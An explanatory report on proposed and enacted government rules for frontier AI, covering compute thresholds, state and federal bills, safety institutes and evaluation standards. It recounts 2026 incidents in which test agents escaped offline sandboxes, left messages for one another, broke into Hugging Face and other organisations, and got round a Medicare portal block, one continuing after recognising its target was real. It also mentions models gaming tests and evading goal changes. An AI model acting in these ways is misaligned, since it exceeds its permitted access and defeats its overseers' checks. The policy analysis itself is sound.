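# Government Tests, Standards and Training Limits for Frontier AI: What Has Been Proposed and How It Has Fared

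## What governments have been asked to do

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and sometimes the companies themselves have asked governments to set official tests for these models, review developers' safety decisions, and limit the scale or speed of training. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that in 2023 OpenAI called for licences for powerful models and the European Union reworked its draft AI Act to cover generative systems. By early December 2026, the EU and a few US states had laws requiring developers to manage their models' gravest risks and report serious incidents. Few laws went further, and neither US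 nor EU AI law required developers to get permission before training or releasing a model.

### How a frontier model comes about

Development begins with pretraining, in which the developer trains a neural network to predict the next fragment in an enormous body of text and code. The network's adjustable numbers, called weights, can number in the hundreds of billions or more. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. Pretraining takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months and produces a model with broad knowledge but little ability to follow instructions.

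Further training supplies that ability. Part of it uses worked examples. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Reinforcement learning also helps to turn models into agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The developer's staff can then use the model for programming, testing and research on its successors before the public sees it. Finally, the developer releases the model, either through a service it controls or by publishing the weights as a file, which it cannot later recall.

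A government could intervene at any stage of a model's development or use. Before pretraining, it could require notice or a licence, or forbid runs above a certain size. During training, it could order a pause. It could require tests before the developer's staff use the model. It could also require tests before release, much as governments do for new medicines. After release, it could require incident reports or order the developer to withdraw the model.

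The stage at which a rule applies matters in practice. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents that broke into another company's servers in July 2026 ran mainly on a research model whose reinforcement learning had begun only that spring. OpenAI never intended to release the model, so a rule that took effect at release would never have applied to it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident sets out separate remedies for pretraining, reinforcement learning and evaluation.

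### Training compute

Several laws and proposals classify models by training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. A FLOP is one elementary calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. It is easily confused with FLOP/s, which measures a chip's speed in calculations per second.

The total compute of a training run is the number of chips, multiplied by the rated speed of each, the share of that speed achieved in practice and the duration in seconds. For example, 20,000 chips rated at 10^15 FLOP/s and running at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would perform about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Compute can also be estimated from the model, using the common approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Each token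 requires roughly two operations per weight for the prediction and four for the correction. The cluster in the example could therefore train a model of 500 billion weights on 23 trillion tokens.

Legislators like to use training compute as a measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can test the model yet. But compute is only a proxy for what the model will be able to do, and lawmakers have set thresholds that differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP.

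### Evaluation, benchmark and standard

An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a typical one, the capture-the-flag challenge, in which testers hide secret information on another machine in a network and the model has to break in and retrieve it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which makes results comparable between models. Cybench, which Anthropic began using to test Claude's cyber skills in February 2025, has 40 capture-the-flag challenges. ExploitGym, a harder set that OpenAI uses, has 898 tasks.

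A standard is an agreed document on how to carry out a test or a safety process. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is close to a standard. It is voluntary and explains how developers can meet the AI Act's broadly worded duties, including when they should bring in an outside evaluator.

ExploitGym shows why a benchmark does not remove the need for a standard. Its published scoring code checks both that the model found the flag and that it did so by exploiting the intended weakness. OpenAI says its internal version left out the second check, so two laboratories could report ExploitGym scores that measure different things. A standard could settle which version counts and who must verify that the test machines have no internet connection, a question that mattered in 2026.

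### From disclosure to limits

The lightest demand on developers is to publish and report. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found the same core in all of them: developers should write a safety framework (their own rules on which risks they test for and what they do when a limit is reached), publish at least part of it, assess the risks, and reduce them. Much of this is law. California's act has applied since January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027, according to *United States*, a November 2026 survey by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. California requires incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours where death or serious injury threatens, while deadlines in the EU code range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 for lesser harms. None of this adds much for the leading firms, since 20 AI companies had already promised to manage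 severe risks in this way at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. CSIS observes that the state bills that became law are the ones that mirror industry practice.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them but lets them do so in-house. In the United States, government testing relies on voluntary agreements that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed. Compliance with a June 2026 presidential order on access before release is also voluntary.

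An audit asks whether a company does what its safety framework promises, so it looks at records and decisions as well as at the model. Here the law thins out. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. California and New York both had a duty to use outside assessors in their drafts, and both dropped it. Their final texts only make a developer disclose whether it used one. The EU code does call for outside evaluation of models, with exemptions for a model that resembles one already judged safe and for a developer that cannot find qualified evaluators. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external auditors, again without legal force. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would have the government license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With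 doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

Under an approval system, a developer could not proceed until an authority said yes. The White House considered a similar requirement in the spring of 2026, when its economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe", but it issued only the voluntary June order. A milder approach would let developers proceed unless the government stopped them. The Frontier Act would allow suspension in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a separate bill would require developers to maintain a means of shutting their systems down. Neither has passed. The US government has nonetheless restricted particular models using export controls, which were meant for another purpose. On 12 June 2026, it used them to block non-US citizens from accessing two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and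 Fable.

The strictest proposals would limit training itself. A training cap would forbid runs above a stated number of FLOP, while a pause would temporarily stop advanced development regardless of run size. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence, which they define as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. According to *Legislation to control AI is promising* (Kyler, 2026), the pause would last until a new federal AI department had established safeguards. None of these limits has been put into practice. The closest equivalent is voluntary restraint by a developer, as when OpenAI delayed some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs after the July incident.

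### Safety institutes

A safety institute is a government body that tests frontier models and develops ways to test them. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both had "AI Safety Institute" in their names until 2025, when their governments shifted their focus to security and, in the US, industrial competitiveness.

Most institutes lack a regulator's powers to demand information, attach conditions and punish refusal. CAISI, for example, sees a model before release because the developer has agreed to show it. If its testers find something alarming, they can tell the company and the rest of the government, but they cannot hold the model back. Institutes lack these powers mainly because governments set them up by executive decision, and compelling a company requires a statute. One argument for keeping it this way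 is that a company may be franker with a technical partner than with an authority that can fine it. But the institute then has access only as long as the company is willing to give it. The European AI Office, by contrast, is a regulator. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, receives incident reports, and can place a model under the strictest duties even if its training compute falls below the usual threshold.

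### Why demand for binding rules rose in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems without human guidance. Until then, the case for government review had relied heavily on forecasts of what models might do. Such a model is equally valuable to people defending networks and people attacking them, and Anthropic alone had decided who could use it. According to CSIS, Mythos led an administration that had opposed AI regulation since its first day to consider reviewing models before release.

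From July, developers disclosed that their agents had entered the systems of real organisations, in some cases months earlier. California's reporting duty covers a narrow class of critical incidents, and Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US legislation obliged OpenAI to disclose what its agents had done. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* cites a September poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports a November exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters named AI and data centres as a major factor in their choice, though that question mixes fear of AI with anger over data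 centres. Trump was unmoved and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

### The incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was running several models on the ExploitGym benchmark, with weaker safeguards than its products have, to learn what they could do. It intended the agents to work alone and offline, but they used flaws in an internal server for software packages to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Of the tasks they discussed on this improvised message board, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. While searching for answers, agents obtained login credentials exposed by users of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of the company's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so the next day.

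OpenAI conceded much more in its account of 26 August. The first message dated from 12 May, and an internal team had seen agents reach the internet in late May, yet the staff who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what was happening. OpenAI called the affair a "warning shot" and, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports, a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developer intends) as much as of security. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an outside analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), so the account of the weeks in which the behaviour took hold comes from OpenAI alone.

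OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported that in six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the testing contractor Irregular had left the connection open, and neither firm noticed. One model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Anthropic admitted that it should have checked the connections and watched the logs, and it judged the episode closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its own report gives reason to doubt that judgment, because in all four runs that hit the first organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written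 reasoning that the target was real, and carried on.

The Australian case did less damage but caused a bigger diplomatic row. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending was blocked by the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and found a way round the block. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", and the government was angrier about how long OpenAI took to report the breach. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August and reported it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, in an email to a public mailbox, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

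At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said that the response "was not good enough". He accepted that the agency which runs the portal might never have found the breach without the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had by then warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents.

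## Deciding which developers and models a rule covers

Any law that places duties on developers, such as reporting incidents, must define which developers it covers. Most frontier laws cover a developer once it trains a model with more than a stated amount of compute. Many also consider the developer's size, measured by revenue or spending, and reserve the heaviest duties for the largest firms. These laws use compute and money as proxies for the harm a model could do.

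### Estimating a model's training compute

The approximation C ≈ 6ND (six times weights times tokens) is accurate enough to tell a developer which laws to expect. Suppose a company plans a model with 200 billion weights (2 × 10^11) and 15 trillion tokens of data (1.5 × 10^13). Then

C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is nearly twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 and less than a fifth of the 10^26 that American laws use. The AI Act's strictest duties would apply to the model in Europe, but California's act would not cover it. A model trained on the same data would need about 1.1 trillion weights to reach 10^26. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only part of the network, so N should count only the weights in that part.

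The formula covers only pretraining, and laws differ on what else to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, finds that there is no agreed standard and that published estimates usually cover the final pretraining run but leave out test runs and fine-tuning (further training on narrower data). The EU counts all compute used to improve the model before release, including compute used to generate synthetic training data. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

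Such choices can decide whether a model is covered. Pretraining a model with 50 billion weights on the same 15 trillion tokens takes 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, under half the EU threshold. If the 200-billion-weight model generated all of that text, at two operations per weight for each token, that took another 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. Counting later training closes one gap, but the definition could also be read to make a start-up a frontier developer if it fine-tunes a freely available model whose original training already exceeded 10^26. SB 1047 avoided that result by setting a separate figure for fine-tuning.

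Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise harder cases in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They ask whether a run that fails and restarts from a saved copy should count twice, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. They also imagine a developer using a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then training a successor that stays below the threshold. They think such questions can be answered, but worry that different states will answer them differently and that companies will choose whichever counting method keeps them under the threshold.

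### The thresholds in laws and bills

Most of the table's figures for enacted laws come from *Beyond FLOPs*, a critique by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at Cravath. The FRONTIER Act's tiers come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) published by the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes Illinois's definitions as closely resembling those in California and New York. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the testing bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

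| Measure | Status | Coverage | What coverage triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Models above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 if the training data are mainly biological sequences | Reports to the federal government |
| EU AI Act | Duties began in August 2025 | General-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, plus others that the Commission designates | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports |
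| California SB 1047 | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million in compute | Safety plan, duty of reasonable care |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Models above 10^26 operations; upper tier for developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Safety and transparency duties; upper tier also publishes a safety framework and risk summaries |
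| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | As signed in December 2025: models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, or distilled from such models | Safety and reporting duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Definitions similar to California's | Safety framework, incident reports, audits |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) | Bill | Developers whose systems pass a compute threshold | Compulsory federal testing before release |
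| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | Bill | Any developer that trains, or starts to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | Bill | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Safety framework, registration, annual audit |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier | Bill | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Ongoing assessment by a licensed organisation |
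| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Systems that took over $100 million of compute, offered by operators earning at least $500 million a year from them | Ability to shut down, incident reports, emergency orders |

The 10^26 FLOP threshold has spread as lawmakers copied one another. A failed Utah bill combined it with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and an Arizona proposal copied New York's criteria. Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no research showing that models become especially dangerous at that threshold. SB 1047's supporters mostly defended it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. The European Commission justified its 10^25 threshold by saying that nobody yet understood models above it well enough. The US Treasury applies the EU's figure to investment, barring certain investments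 in Chinese AI systems above 10^25 FLOP and requiring notice of others above 10^23.

Coverage also depends on when the duty begins, and the two House bills differ on this. The FRONTIER Act applies as soon as a developer starts training a model above the threshold, even if it never sells the model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers only operators that offer the technology to others and earn money from it. It also excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

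Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July breach of Hugging Face began in such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but its text is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, which may explain why the bill fits the incident poorly. A lawyer could still argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached the internet, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. That argument would not settle whether the bill covers a model with no customers and no revenue.

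Neither bill had passed by late November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan's office published a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act on 19 November but not the new text, so the table uses the July version's tiers.

### Why legislators chose compute

A developer knows how much compute it will use before training starts, but learns its revenue and user numbers only after release. A regulator can also check the compute used afterwards, and because frontier runs are so expensive, a high threshold does not cover universities and small companies. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, who are critical of compute thresholds, concede that a law needs some bright line, because a multi-part qualitative test would leave developers unsure whether the law applied to them.

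A regulator can also learn something about a model from its training compute. A model's average prediction error falls fairly smoothly as developers increase compute, data and the number of weights together, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws. Practical skills improve less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions could barely do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped.

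Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring. A test that accepts only exact answers gives no credit for getting steadily closer, so gradual progress looks sudden. Others usually reply that exact success is often what matters, since a self-driving car either crashes or does not. Either way, the dispute is a reason not to treat a threshold as the point where danger begins. If skills can appear abruptly at amounts of compute that nobody predicted, the threshold can only show regulators where to start looking. The article similarly recommends compute as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

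### Where compute misleads

When legislators first wrote compute thresholds, pretraining accounted for about 99 per cent of a model's training compute. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, drew much of its skill from reinforcement learning and from working through a problem at length before answering. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, outside observers estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of training compute came after pretraining, and they expected that share to rise. If the law counts this later training, a developer that uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining would cross a legal threshold of 10^26 when later training makes up 15 per cent of the total.

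Counting all training compute still leaves out the compute used to run the model. A reasoning model generally does better on hard problems when it has more computing time, so the same weights can be more or less capable depending on how much the operator provides. o1-mini, a small version of o1, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. They ask why hundreds of such models working in parallel should count as safer than one large model. A legislator could add run-time compute to the total, but then a popular chatbot might cross the threshold just by answering many ordinary questions.

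A newer flagship model can use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI getting more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from a larger pretraining run. It expected the next generation to use more compute again, so the break in the link between compute and capability may be temporary.

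Distillation creates a more lasting gap. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger one, and the student gains much of the larger model's skill with a fraction of the compute. New York's act, as signed, covered students of covered models. The FRONTIER Act's definition adds up work on a "preceding foundation model" and does not mention students trained from scratch. New designs can create a similar gap by reducing the compute a model needs. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind model that matched standard designs with less than a sixth of the training tokens, which at equal size means less than a sixth of the compute.

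How much this weakens a law depends on which developers it is meant to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold set today. The models that fall below it are more likely to be smaller versions of a flagship model or imitations by less advanced companies. Anthropic took a similar position when it endorsed SB 53, calling 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" while warning that some powerful models might not be covered.

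California's governor, Gavin Newsom, argued in his veto of SB 1047 that a small, specialised model could be as dangerous as a large general one. A second, lower threshold can deal with part of this problem when legislators know in advance which specialism worries them. Executive Order 14110, for example, set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences a thousand times lower than for other models.

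Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that developers might stop training just below the threshold and sell worse models. This seems unlikely for the leading companies, because a weaker flagship model would cost them far more than the paperwork most current laws require. It is more plausible for a company whose planned model already falls near the threshold, or under a law with much heavier duties.

### How a fixed number ages

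Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. When it improves by a factor g each year, a capability that needs C operations today will need C / g^t in t years. If efficiency triples every year, what takes 10^26 FLOP now will take

10^26 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

three years later. A model with the capabilities that the American threshold was meant to catch would by then be below the EU's threshold as well.

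Estimates of g vary widely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. At that rate, the requirement after three years would be 6.3 × 10^24. A 2024 study by Epoch AI and collaborators put the doubling time for language models at about eight months, close to the tripling assumed above, but its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from five months to 14. The three-year requirement would then be between 7 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25, a 25-fold range. These estimates are based on how well older models predicted text, so they are a poor guide to the gains from reinforcement learning. Legislators cannot use them to write a precise schedule for lowering a threshold.

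Between 2010 and May 2024, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year. After three more years at that pace, the largest training runs would use 64 to 125 times as much compute. A threshold originally set at the frontier would then equal about one per cent of the compute used in the largest runs, and would cover many companies that are not leading developers.

Both trends make a fixed number less accurate, but they require opposite corrections. If the danger comes from a particular capability, such as useful help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as that capability becomes cheaper to train. If the danger comes from the unknown abilities of the newest models, the threshold should rise as new models advance, assuming defenders use the intervening time to prepare for the older ones. If a statute does not specify which danger it addresses, a regulator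 has no basis for deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold.

A threshold set in dollars allows more computation as chips become more cost-effective. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the Kill Switch Act's $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. If chips become twice as cost-effective, it buys 1.4 × 10^26. California's legislators added the same sum to SB 1047 so that cheaper computing would not gradually bring in small developers. However, a dollar threshold does not fall when better algorithms let developers achieve the same capabilities for less money.

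### Power to change the number

Most drafters expected their thresholds to go out of date. The threshold in Executive Order 14110 was explicitly temporary. California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027. The EU can designate models below 10^25 and lets a developer argue that a model above that threshold is safe. The Kill Switch Act would have the Department of Homeland Security revise its definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, weighing the burden on small businesses against capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity.

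The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but only Congress could do that. This limit would protect developers from a regulator that steadily widened its own reach, but a dangerous model trained with 10^25 FLOP would stay outside the act until Congress amended it.

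Letting a regulator raise or lower the threshold would fit the evidence better, but the regulator would have to understand the technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that government has enough of this expertise. They also point out that even frequent updates cannot fix a measure that no longer tracks capability.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing coverage on the company rather than the product. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI with banking, where products change quickly and a failure in a firm's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators can focus on the product because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

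A rule that applies to companies covers risks that have little to do with any one model, such as a spy stealing an algorithm, an employee sabotaging safety systems, or a developer combining a capable general agent with a weaker model trained on dangerous biological data. The list of companies that spend billions on AI also changes more slowly than the list of frontier models, so a threshold based on company spending should need fewer updates.

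SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already combine the two approaches, using compute to define which developers are covered and money to decide how much each must do. The safety frameworks they require still apply to frontier models, so under the FRONTIER Act a top-tier company could leave a small but capable model out of its framework if the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

A revenue test on its own would exempt a rich laboratory with nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, began with a plan to release no product until it had built a superintelligent system. The FRONTIER Act's spending test only partly solves the problem, because a developer that meets it counts as "large" only if it also has more than $50 million in revenue over three years. A company that spent $5 billion and earned nothing would stay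 in the lowest tier. It would have to report serious incidents, but it would not have to register, and it would have to produce a transparency report only when it released a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would cover the same company in full, starting in the year it planned to spend the money. But their threshold is higher for smaller spenders, since the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion over 36 months averages only $333 million a year.

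Rules that use a spending threshold also have to define which spending counts. A draft statute by Ball counts spending that accounting rules recognise and that goes mainly to frontier research, but excludes general overhead. The FRONTIER Act counts development spending however a company books it, so a firm cannot shrink the total by treating some costs as long-term investments. Under either definition, a conglomerate that trains models in the same data centres that run its other products would have to divide the costs between them. That could lead to disputes much like those over compute, though auditors have more practice with disputes over spending.

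The weakness of a spending test is that it misses dangerous models built cheaply, such as one distilled from a rival's system for a few million dollars. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this because they are concerned with the most advanced systems, which they expect to come from five to ten American firms. If those systems' abilities become cheap to reproduce within a few years, as the efficiency estimates suggest, their rule will cover the companies that first develop a dangerous capability but miss many of those that later copy it.

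### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A law could instead cover models that can do something dangerous, such as break into well-defended networks. This would cover a small dangerous model and exempt a large harmless one. But these abilities appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, so it would become clear only late whether the law covers a model. Researchers also disagree about what some results mean, such as whether models that deceived their developers in experiments to avoid having their goals changed would do so in ordinary use.

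Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection is that if legal duties begin when a developer discovers a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look for it. That would be especially harmful while the public depends on the companies for most of what it knows about their models.

The objection is much weaker when the duty to test comes first. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their systems for testing whatever results they expected. The EU's power to designate models covers some that such a threshold would miss, but the Commission must first learn that a model below the threshold is unusually capable. Once a model has been tested, its capability can determine how strict the later duties are, as long as regulators and developers agree on what counts as a sound test.

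## Writing an official standard for testing models

A law that bases duties on test results needs an agreed way of testing. By early December 2026, official bodies in the United States, Europe and Asia had published plenty of advice on how to run tests, most of it voluntary, but far less on which results should oblige a developer to act.

### What a testing standard has to fix

Suppose a government wants to know whether a model would help criminals break into company networks. Its standard would have to specify eight things, shown here with invented examples.

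| What the standard fixes | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk and threat | A criminal with basic programming skills uses the model to enter a mid-sized company's network |
| Tasks | 200 simulated networks, each with a known weakness |
| Tools and effort | Common hacking software, no safeguards, $100 of computing per task |
| Attempts | One per task |
| Human comparison | People with the same basic skills who have only a search engine |
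| Scoring | A program checks that the model retrieved a hidden file by using the intended weakness |
| Uncertainty | A 95 per cent interval around the share of tasks solved |
| Trigger | Duties begin at 65 per cent |

The threat comes first because every later choice depends on it. "Cyber risk" is too vague to test, but once testers specify an attacker, they can work out how much skill the model has to supply and what counts as success. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the testing bodies of nine countries and the EU. It advises testers to define the ability they want to measure before they choose any tasks, and to state what they have left out. It also warns that testers who use automatic marking may favour skills that are easy to mark. A multiple-choice quiz on network security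 costs little to run, but a model could pass it and still be unable to get into a network.

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model. A clearer prompt, better software tools or more computing time can raise a model's score, so too little effort can make a dangerous model look safe. The score can also depend on which company runs the model, since some providers limit the length of text it can handle or store its weights less precisely. The standard must also say whether safeguards are on during a test. Someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards, so testers should turn them off when studying that threat. When testing for misuse through a public chatbot, they should leave the safeguards on and try to get round them. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier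 AI National Security Testing*.

Elicitation can also exaggerate what a model can do. If testers adjust their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score, the prompts become fitted to those tasks. The International Network counts this among the most common and serious mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five tasks, making adjustments on 70 to 80 per cent of the set and keeping the rest for the final score.

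The number of attempts can change a result just as much. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1 and k = 10, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65. One tester could therefore truthfully report 10 per cent and another 65 per cent for the same model. The higher figure suits an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, since one success is enough, while the lower figure suits an attacker who would be detected after one failure.

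Scores also need a human comparison. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISI, which the government had by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, about 30 frontier models typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67 per cent. Those figures alone do not show how much a model would help a novice make a weapon. Measuring that would require an uplift study, in which testers give the same task to two groups of novices, one with the model and one with only a search engine.

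When no program can check an answer, testers often have another model mark it. The International Network wants them to compare a sample of that model's marks with human ones. Models also find ways to score points without doing the task, such as looking up answers online or deleting a check that they fail. Testers can cut the internet connection and search the transcripts for cheating. Models that behave differently when something in the task suggests a test are harder to detect, because their written reasoning does not always show that they have noticed.

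### What official bodies have written

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, does most of this work. Its AI 800 series is voluntary guidance for developers. AI 800-1, on preventing deliberate misuse of models, reached its second draft in January 2025, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024). AI 800-2 explains how to choose automated benchmarks, run them and report the results. CAISI released a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presented findings on how reliably agents perform. AI 800-3 covers statistics, and NIST describes AI 800-4 as a survey of practices and challenges after deployment.

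NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, sets out a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own tests. The method would suit a hospital checking a diagnostic tool, but it would not give a regulator comparable results from two frontier developers, because each could build a different test. NIST began a more formal project in 2025, when it invited comments on the outline of a general testing standard meant to fit with those of ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies.

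Since July 2026 NIST has also run a blind-testing programme, in which developers volunteer their models for tests on unseen data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* lists the first subjects as quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. NIST cautions that early results may not predict performance elsewhere and do not amount to government approval. The programme could provide a way to run an official safety test, but its first subjects have little to do with the catastrophic risks that frontier laws address.

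The White House has its own testing framework, which is also voluntary. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House announced on 3 August 2026 that the framework was final, but did not disclose the document or its testing metrics. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping test questions secret can be useful, but when the method is secret too, outsiders cannot repeat the test or judge whether it measures the right thing, so it is of little use as a standard.

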